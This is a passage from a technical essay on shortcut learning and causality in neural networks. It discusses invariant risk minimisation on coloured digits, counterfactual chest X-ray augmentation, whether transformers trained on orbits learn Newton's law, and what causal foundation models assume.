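In these examples the neglected cue was no more reliable than the one the network used. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the neglected cue is more reliable. They distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). One cue was right 90% of the time, and the other was less predictive but had a larger signal. When that signal was large enough, networks relied more on the less predictive cue.

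Linear models had little of this bias, because a bad weighting causes errors that keep correcting it. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias, and adding layers increased it. Hermann and colleagues got a similar result with a standard image network that had to classify pictures by the colours of a circle and a square. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network favoured the circle even if its colour was the less reliable cue.

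Later work has found the same order of learning in other settings. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) establishes a version of it for networks with one hidden layer, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows that a simplified attention model learns features one at a time, strongest first. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), networks learned coarse patterns in images at the expense of fine ones. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn the average of each class first, then simple correlations, then subtler statistics. It warns that the bias toward simple patterns may lie partly in the data, where such patterns may just be more common.

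The optimiser matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that in a simple linear network, gradient descent learns the strongest components first, while an idealised version of the Muon optimiser learns all of them at the same speed. The paper also cites evidence that faster learning can come with more reliance on spurious features, so Muon may not prevent shortcuts.

Examples in which the shortcut fails push the model towards other cues. Suppose colour matches the label in 98.2% of examples, and training has settled on a colour score of 4. Each exception then has a pull of 0.982, while every other example has a pull of 0.018. The exceptions are only 1.8% of the examples, but they supply half of the remaining pressure to learn shape. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the exceptions can be enough to overcome it in capable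 models. This requires exceptions in the training data and a cue that explains them.

### The coloured digits

The standard test case comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They gave handwritten digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Shape therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, with some errors, and varied the error rate between environments:

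| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Colour is the better predictor in this training data, unlike in the stars and moons example, where the rules predict equally well. Even a learner with no preference for easy cues would therefore use colour.

More data of the same kind would not help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which the best rule minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and to record the labels given the rule. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, and another rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe. The shortcut leaves about 0.47 bits to record per label, so after about 21,000 examples the other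 rule needs fewer bits in total, and in this case more data does favour it over the shortcut.

In the coloured digits, knowing only the colour leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, knowing only the shape leaves 0.81, and knowing both leaves 0.51. With enough data, it is worth adding shape to the rule, but never worth dropping colour.

### A modular network that follows colour

Suppose a network has one module that receives only a greyscale image and another that receives only the colour. Each module outputs a score for or against a label, and the network adds the scores. In the pooled training data, the best scores are the log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour.

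When shape and colour agree, the total is 2.83, which means a 94% chance that they are right. When they disagree, colour outweighs shape by 0.64, which means a 65% chance that colour is right. Shape affects how confident the network is, but the answer always follows colour, so the network is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

The modular design is working correctly, but one of the two modules represents the shortcut. Neither module has collapsed, each represents exactly one factor, and the connections are as sparse as they could be.

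A fixed causal graph would do better here. A digit's shape affects its label and the label affects its colour, so a network restricted to the label's direct causes would ignore colour. But the designer has to know which module to disconnect.

Suppose the designer does disconnect the colour module from the output, so that only the shape module is connected to it. If the modules can exchange messages, as they can in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, the colour module can still send the shape module a signal for whether the digit is red or green. Using that signal raises training accuracy from 75% to 85%, so training will tend to strengthen it. Limiting communication may not help, because the signal needs only one bit. The designer would have to cut the channel completely to block this route, which would also block any useful messages.

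With raw images, a shortcut can also get into the variables themselves. Suppose the designer of a pneumonia detector adds an internal variable called "lung damage" and lets the diagnosis depend on nothing else. If training rewards only correct diagnoses, this variable can store which hospital the image came from. The graph still looks right because it has an arrow from "lung damage" to "pneumonia".

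Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe a similar problem in robots. If an object always appears against the same background in training, a robot may learn to choose its actions partly from the background. Ideally, the robot's action a would depend only on a core feature u, such as the object's shape and position, and not on a shortcut v, such as the background, so that P(a | u, v) = P(a | u). When u and v always occur together in training, good performance on the training data doesn't show that this equality holds.

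Finally, the shortcut's correlation with the label may stay the same in every training environment. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have looked just as stable as shape. A method that searches for stable relationships would then have no basis for rejecting colour, however many images it received.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for cases where the environments do differ. The training data label each example's environment but don't identify which cues are shortcuts. IRM treats a cue as trustworthy if the best way to use it is the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the usual practice of shuffling data before training because it discards the information about which relationships are stable.

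The link to causation is that a prediction rule which uses only the direct causes of a label remains the best one when somebody intervenes on other variables, as long as the mechanism for the label stays the same. Let Φ turn an input into a representation, w turn that representation into a prediction, and R^e be the average loss in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w minimises R^e(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

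It is hard to solve one minimisation problem inside another, so the practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the whole prediction and multiplies its output by a number w fixed at 1. It then minimises

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ(∂R^e(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The second term is a penalty that grows if making the predictions larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

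We can work this out for the coloured digits by writing the labels as 1 and −1 and using half the squared error as the loss. A colour rule that predicts 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other is too strong in the first environment, where the best values are 0.6 and −0.6, and too weak in the second, where they are 0.8 and −0.8. The derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalties add up to 0.0098. The best shape rule predicts 0.5 or −0.5 in both environments and has no penalty. Its total loss is 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the colour rule, so its loss plus λ times the penalty is lower once λ is greater than about 24.5.

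Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Training | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network scored slightly above 85% in training, probably because it also memorised some images. IRM came within about six points of a network trained without colour information, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. This is good evidence that differences between environments can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut when a modular design could not.

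### When the remedy fails

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds stable relationships in a linear setting if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, but left the nonlinear case open. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied both cases in a model where some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others have one that varies between environments.

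In the linear case, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features. If an image's background had 100 varying features, IRM would need at least 101 environments. The coloured digits have one varying feature and two environments, which may partly explain why IRM did well on them.

In the nonlinear case, a predictor can nearly minimise IRM's penalised objective by behaving like the stable predictor on data that resemble the training environments and relying on shortcuts elsewhere. If the shortcuts reverse in a sufficiently different test environment, its accuracy is close to zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues show similar results for several proposed alternatives to IRM.

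Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that IRM can fail with only two yes-or-no inputs. They changed the digit example so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The optimal predictor under the practical version of IRM outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it follows shape but outputs only about 0.29, so it still uses colour.

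In both environments the first number is overconfident and the second is underconfident. The two errors cancel, so making all the predictions larger or smaller would not reduce the loss, and the penalty is zero even though the predictor uses colour. When the test reverses the colours, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM. All three predictors choose the same labels here, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist with infinitely many training environments.

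Training can also get stuck on a predictor that always gives both labels a probability of one half. This predictor has no penalty, because no rescaling improves it. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), IRM trained with one optimisation method ended with a loss of 0.69 on the coloured digits, the same as this predictor's. With another method, IRM did better in training, but its test loss was still 0.69.

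Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later compared methods for handling new environments in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Under the same conditions, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The large gain on the coloured digits, where the shortcut was simple and its reliability visibly changed, did not carry over to their benchmark as a whole, though they did not conclude that improvement was impossible.

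### Breaking the correlation in the data

Another approach is to change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. For the coloured digits, we could add a copy of every image with the other colour and the same label. Colour would match the label in 85% of the originals and 15% of the copies, or 50% overall, so it would not help predict the label. This works with any architecture, but we need to know that colour should not affect the answer and be able to change it without changing anything else.

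Some methods look for the overused cues automatically. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, find the parts of an image whose removal would push a classifier towards the wrong answer. They cover those parts and train the classifier on the altered image with its original label, so it must learn from what remains. For one widely used image model, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ordinary photographs and by 18 points on a test set of unfamiliar kinds of images. The covered part may be a genuine feature, such as a swan's head, so the method encourages the classifier to use several cues but does not identify which are causal.

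For robots, Tong and colleagues generate videos of the same actions with new backgrounds and lighting. They report that this improved success in unfamiliar conditions by more than 54%, but adding too much synthetic video can make performance worse.

When a method checks for shortcuts can also matter. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training and can learn to favour long or neatly formatted ones. The method rewrites the surface of a preferred answer, measures how much its score changes, and gives less weight to examples with large changes. This raised accuracy on a hard set of comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0%. Measuring the changes only once, before the reward model was trained, lowered accuracy to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned its shortcuts and the measurements picked out the wrong examples.

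Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used a generator with an explicit causal model. Their classifiers had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The researchers selected training images so that the view predicted effusion. Under the strongest bias, 81% of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images.

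The generator then produced a version of each training image with the other view, and the researchers added these to the training data. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they changed the view of test images and counted how often the classifier changed its answer about effusion. They used a separately adapted generator for this test, so that a classifier could not do well merely by fitting the quirks of the first one. The results under the strongest bias were as follows, where AUC measures how well a classifier separates the two classes, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation:

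| Training data | Change rate | AUC on real images | AUC gap between views, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.593 | 0.703 | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 0.468 | 0.734 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary alterations, such as cropping | 0.655 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| Counterfactual images added | 0.115 | 0.712 | 0.071 |

Adding counterfactual images cut the change rate by about four-fifths, to slightly above the 0.070 for an untreated classifier trained without the bias. Ordinary alterations did not help because they do not change the view. On real images, however, the four methods had similar AUCs, and repeating rare combinations gave the smallest gap between the views. The clearest evidence for the counterfactual method therefore comes from generated images, and the value of that evidence depends on how accurate those images are.

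That accuracy depends on the generator's causal assumption that each image results from four recorded causes (view, sex, age and effusion) and noise that is independent of them. This assumption rules out unobserved confounders. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test it with observational data and that real data probably violate it.

Xing and colleagues tested whether the inferred noise was independent of the view and found that it was not. A simple classifier could recover the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.967. When the generator changes the view but keeps the noise, the new image may therefore retain traces of the old view. The generator may also change other features that were correlated with the view in the training data. For instance, patients too ill to stand are more often X-rayed lying down, from front to back, so changing the view could also alter signs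 of illness that nobody recorded. Because the generated images may differ from what a second X-ray of the same patient would have shown, Xing and colleagues describe them as counterfactuals relative to the fitted model.

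## A test case: planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A network that recognises hospitals instead of pneumonia fails when the hospitals change. Planetary orbits are a harder case, because there are two good ways to predict them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and sun,

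F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who only has to say where a planet will be next can use either account. But Newton's law also gives the forces, and it still works for systems that have no ellipses, such as three stars of similar mass.

### Accurate orbits, strange forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer learned to predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than if it had assumed that each planet stayed where it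 was.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small amount of data, to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network estimated the rest poorly. Three leading language models of the time also did badly on a similar task, in which they were not told that the numbers were forces.

In a larger test with about 10,000 solar systems, the network had to predict only the size of the force. A program then used symbolic regression to search for a simple formula that matched the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance.

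As a control, Vafa and colleagues used a very simple learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search program recovered Newton's law from this learner's predictions in all five samples. The known forces and the program were therefore good enough to recover the law when the learner worked from the right variables. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa limits the claim to what such models have done so far and leaves open what they could do.

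### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also designed a general test, the inductive bias probe, for whether a pretrained network favours solutions that depend on the true state of a system. In the board game Othello, for example, the network reads a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The probe works as follows:

1. Label every state 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, so that two lists of moves that lead to the same board have the same label.
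2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and record its predictions for other inputs.
3. Repeat this with 100 different labellings, then compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Let φ(x) be the state for input x, and m(x) the prediction of the fine-tuned network. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB is high if the network gives the same prediction for the same state, and D-IB is high if it tends to give different predictions for different states. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

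They tested Othello and a simpler "lattice" task, in which the network reads moves to the left, to the right or on the spot along a line of five positions:

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
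| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On their original task, the pretrained networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But a network can predict a legal move without representing the exact state, because different states can allow the same moves, as the three middle positions on the line do. The pretrained networks tended to group such states together. For the transformer in Othello, D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

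For orbits, the state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the probe uses simple functions of these as labels and compares the network with a learner that has the true state. The result is a curve instead of a pair of scores. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

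These scores call for some caution. Pretraining lowered the transformer's D-IB in Othello from 0.84 to 0.62, yet it raised the network's accuracy at judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues report correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 between probe scores and accuracy on three such questions, but they leave out the sign. Recalculating from the published scores gives correlations of the same size, but negative, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse on the questions. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained network with an extreme score.

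This may be because the probe labels boards at random, whereas similar boards usually have similar answers to real questions. A network that treats similar boards alike will have a low D-IB but may quickly learn to answer useful questions. The strange force formulas therefore give stronger evidence than the probe scores do that the orbit network had not learned Newton's law.

### Three changes to the design

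Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer failed because it lacked suitable inductive biases. They add three, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a star of fixed mass.

The first change replaces the bins with continuous coordinates. The original network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that Vafa and colleagues' trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, it is hard for a network to compute distances, and therefore forces. In small experiments with wave-shaped data, ten times as many bins required about fourteen times as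 much data for an equally good map.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A network that forecasts many steps must use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors grew until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change is therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learns to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size Liu and colleagues tested.

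These two changes produced good orbits, but still not a precise representation of forces. The third change limits how far back the network can look. Newton's laws determine a planet's acceleration from its position, so for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is 1. In a time step of 0.2, the planet might move from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). In the next step, it would reach (1.02, 0.20) if it continued in a straight line, but it actually reaches (0.98, 0.20). The difference of −0.04 in x is (0.2)² times an acceleration of −1, towards the star. A network that is given only two positions therefore has to compute the effect of gravity in some form to predict the next one well.

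A network that sees a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity inside their networks, using linear readouts:

| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. The long window also gave more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two points.

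This is good evidence for the architecture view, because both networks predicted well and one design choice changed which quantities they represented most precisely. It also shows that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law can still have learned something true and useful about planets. Liu makes this point in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* with the example of a thrown ball, whose path people can predict without knowing any equations.

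### What the short window assumes

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* describes the three biases as simple and general, and says the law is "impossible to learn" without them. But the window of two positions is specific. Liu and colleagues chose it because they knew that Newton's equation is second-order, which means that position and velocity together determine what happens next. A researcher who did not know this would probably have chosen the long window, which predicted best and led to ellipses.

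The short window also works only if the star's mass never changes. If GM were 2 in the example above, the planet's next position after the same two would be about (0.94, 0.20) instead of (0.98, 0.20). Two positions are not enough to identify which star the planet is orbiting, but three are, because they show the acceleration. The stars that Vafa and colleagues simulated differed in mass by up to a factor of ten, so a window of two would not have been enough for their data. The simulation of Liu and colleagues also cannot show whether a network has learned how the force depends on mass. They speculate that a force-based model would work better in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this, and their short-window network would predict the wrong positions for a planet orbiting a heavier star.

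Some later designs keep the long window. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines* (Yang, 2026) added the output of a network designed for interacting pairs of bodies to a transformer's input. This removed 58% of the gap between how well the transformer represented ellipses and how well it represented forces. When the extra network was optional, the transformer mostly did not use it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also kept the bins in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. Their best design for learning forces used positions relative to the star, with extra training to make the network's representation of each body change consistently over time. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for a plain transformer. A perfect score is 1, and 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The advantage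 persisted when they doubled the star's mass, but the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass, so this doesn't test whether the network learned how gravity depends on mass.

More accurate forecasts did not always follow the laws of physics more closely. Another design, which uses the distances and relative motions of pairs of bodies, cut the error in forecast positions by about two-thirds, but its forecast orbits were worse at conserving angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit.

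### Whether fine-tuning erased the law

In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues blame the test instead of the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal values. On unfamiliar systems, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout from the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass.

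That could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those from systems whose stars had different masses.

The readout is also weaker evidence for Newton's law than it may seem. Its correlation of 0.91 means it accounts for at most 83% of the variance in the force. Liu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 for force in the network that they classify as fitting ellipses. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data, but a readout of this quality does not rule out an ellipse-based model. When Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that matched their readout, the best candidate was 0.1/r² plus a complicated sine term and did not contain the product of the masses. In one of the simpler candidates, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

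Both sides could be right about the original network. It may have contained a good deal of information about forces, as Internò and colleagues found, but not used that information when it learned a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

### If nobody knew the law

In all these experiments the researchers already knew Newton's law, and they used it to choose the short window, to decide what to look for inside the networks and to judge the resulting formulas. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their readouts require knowing in advance what to look for, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can test only a world model that someone has already proposed.

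Some checks would still work for an unknown law. One is to extract a formula from several separate samples and see whether it stays the same, as Vafa and colleagues did with five samples. If the formula changes, the network has probably not learned a single law. A consistent formula doesn't prove that it has, though, because a network that only fits ellipses could also produce one.

Researchers could also test the assumption behind a short window, which is that only position and velocity matter. If the assumption is right, older positions should become less useful as measurements become more precise. If they stay useful, either the assumption is wrong or the older positions carry information about something unmeasured, such as the star's mass.

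The most informative check is an experiment of the kind van Aalst and colleagues recommend, one for which the rival models predict different results. Suppose a sudden push moves a planet onto a new ellipse. A network that fits one ellipse to all the past positions in its window will probably make wrong predictions until the positions from before the push drop out. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should be right again as soon as both come from after the push. This experiment requires two competing models and a way to disturb the system, but no knowledge of gravity.

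Liu similarly recommends training on more varied tasks. Ellipses can't describe chaotic motion, for example, but Newton's laws apply to it as well as to planets. Success across such changes would justify a claim about the mechanism, but only for the kinds of change the researchers had tried. To show that a network had learned how gravity depends on mass, they would have to vary the masses and check the size of the force as well as its direction.

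## Whether pretraining can supply the missing assumptions

Liu and colleagues gave their network a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Researchers who do not know the law behind their data might hope that a network could learn suitable causal biases from many other systems and apply them to a new dataset. Some networks train on simulated causal systems, for which the programmers know the right answers. Language models train on text, much of which is about causes and effects.

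### Training on simulated systems

The procedure for training on simulations is:

1. Draw a random causal model, with its graph, mechanisms and noise.
2. Run the model to produce a dataset.
3. Work out the right answer from the model. This may be the graph itself or the result of a simulated intervention.
4. Show the network only the dataset, and adjust its parameters so that it gives the right answer a higher probability.

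After many repetitions, training ends and the parameters stay fixed. The network then handles each new dataset in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference because most of the computation happens once, in advance. Real data can rarely replace the simulations, because step 3 requires an answer that ordinary records do not contain.

A well-trained network's output approaches the probability of each answer given the data, on the assumption that the simulator produced the data. For two graphs G₁ and G₂ and a dataset D,

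P(G₁ | D) / P(G₂ | D) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(D | G₁) / P(D | G₂)]

where P(G₁) and P(G₂) are how often the simulator draws each graph. Suppose a simulator produces only the two coin worlds, and X causes Y in four out of five of them. Both worlds make any dataset equally likely, so the last ratio is 1. The network will give X → Y a probability of 80% after ten rows or ten billion. Its average answer for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) will be 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.70, which is wrong in both worlds.

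### Identifiability still applies

In 2015, David Lopez-Paz and colleagues hoped that this kind of training would "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions". *Demystifying Amortized Causal Discovery with Transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using pairs of variables.

Passive data can reveal which of two variables causes the other if we restrict the mechanisms enough. A common restriction is additive noise, where the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Usually no model of this form fits the same data with cause and effect swapped. The main exception is a linear function with Gaussian variables, where both directions fit.

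Montagna and colleagues trained a transformer called CSIvA on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 observations each. It usually found the right causal direction in new datasets from the same type of causal model. On types of mechanism missing from its training data, it did about as well as random guessing.

They also built a case in which two permitted models with opposite causal directions produce exactly the same data. In one, X causes Y, with Y = −X + N, where X and N are independent and have the same skewed distribution (a Gumbel distribution). In the other, Y causes X, with X = ln(1 + e^(−Y)) plus independent noise. A network trained on only one of these models gave the right direction for data from that model, because its training data left out the other, but a network trained equally on both could only guess. None of the networks beat guessing on linear Gaussian data either.

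More varied simulations did help where the causal direction was identifiable. Training on a mix of mechanism types, with the same total number of datasets, cut the error rate on linear and nonlinear data from about 50% to about 20%. Montagna and colleagues argue that exact coincidences like the Gumbel pair are rare, so a broad mixture need not create much ambiguity. Pretraining can therefore replace a narrow assumption with a broader one, which helps someone who does not know which type of mechanism produced their data.

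### A bias that scale does not remove

Many networks for causal discovery estimate the probability of each arrow separately and then draw the arrows independently. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning* that this design causes errors that neither a larger network nor more data can remove.

Suppose a simulator draws X → T → Y and X ← T ← Y equally often, with parameters that give both models the same observational distribution. A perfectly trained network gives each direction of each arrow a probability of one half. Sampling the two arrows' directions independently then produces X → T ← Y a quarter of the time. That graph is impossible because it makes X and Y independent, and they are correlated in the data.

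The problem gets slightly worse with more variables. Suppose n variables are all linked to a central one, at most one of them is a cause of it, and each is equally likely to be that cause. The chance of drawing two or more causes is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is 0.25 for two variables and rises towards 1 − 2/e, or about 0.264.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a network that predicts which pairs of variables have a direct link and which triples have the form X → T ← Y. Under standard assumptions, passive data are enough to identify both features. On a real biological dataset, the network beat others of this kind by more than 50% on a count of wrong arrows. This supports the view that architecture matters, although the better architecture works by predicting only what the data can determine.

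### What causal foundation models assume

A causal foundation model is a network pretrained in this way for use on many new datasets. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, compare three that estimate the effects of treatments: CausalPFN, Do-PFN and CausalFM. Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDFM*, present a model that infers graphs, and Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, one that predicts counterfactuals. Their simulators build in different assumptions:

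| Model | What it estimates | What its simulator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | Average outcome under each treatment | The data record every confounder, and people of every kind sometimes get each treatment |
| Do-PFN | Distribution of outcomes under each treatment | Very little, so some effects are not identifiable |
| CausalFM | Distribution of treatment effects | One of three settings that the user chooses, such as the front-door setting |
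| CDFM | Causal graph | A wide range of mechanisms, with hidden confounders in 15% of training batches |
| CAFE | Outcome for one individual under another treatment | Additive noise and no unrecorded variables |

CausalPFN's estimates converge to the true effect as a dataset grows if and only if the effect is identifiable among the models its simulator can produce. This guarantee assumes that the real system is one of those models. In the diet records without sodium, the true value of P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) is 0.469. A network trained only on simulated systems without hidden confounders should instead approach 0.375, with less uncertainty as the number of records grows, while the estimate of a network also trained on confounded systems should remain uncertain.

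Good benchmark results do not establish which simulator to trust. Stith and colleagues compare the three models on job training data, with simulated outcomes that depend only on recorded characteristics. This rules out hidden confounders, so the test can measure how accurate a model is when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds. They also note that nobody has published research on the quality of the simulators behind these models.

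One alternative is to assume less. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) uses a simulator that gives some probability to every causal model consistent with the data. Another alternative is to let the user add knowledge. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes a network called Use What You Know, which takes both the dataset and a partial list of which variables influence which others.

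Qiao and colleagues write that the role of a foundation model is to learn a broad range of assumptions, "not to remove" them. When they adapted CDFM to pairs of variables, it scored about 50% on linear Gaussian data, as the theory requires, and at least 97% once they added a slight curve to the mechanism. On measurements from a real light tunnel, the pretrained model found 62% of the true arrows, and 89% of the arrows it reported were right. On 95 real cause-effect pairs, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 67%.

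CDFM's output format also hides some confounding. If one variable affects another and the two share a hidden cause, the correct output in training is just the arrow from the first variable to the second. Even a perfect answer from CDFM on the diet records would therefore not reveal the confounder.

Han and colleagues tested a well-trained network on a case where its assumptions allow several answers. They built six models of a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable, all of which produce the same data. Suppose we lower T by 2 for one person. In three of the models Y does not change, in two it falls by 1, and in one it falls by 2/3. With 1,000 observations, CAFE's output came close to the correct probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. More data made the output more accurate but did not make any of the six models more likely than the others. The probabilities come from the simulator, which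 draws the six models equally often. If it never drew models in which Y comes before T, the probabilities would be 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

Predictions can still be accurate when the assumptions are broken. Han and colleagues tested CAFE on a simulated production line with 104 unrecorded variables and noise that was not additive. For one change in the force of a press, CAFE correctly predicted whether a component would have passed inspection 98% of the time, compared with 93% for assuming that nothing would change. But CAFE's theory does not guarantee that result, so a user could not have counted on it in advance.

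### What text can teach about causes

Text describes many real systems that no simulator covers. A language model performs no interventions during pretraining, but its training text can include their results. If an article reports that 25% of patients survived in a trial where everybody got a drug, a model that learns to predict that sentence has learned a value of P(survival | do(drug)). This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the value comes from an experiment that has already been done. Text also describes mechanisms and explains why particular events happened.

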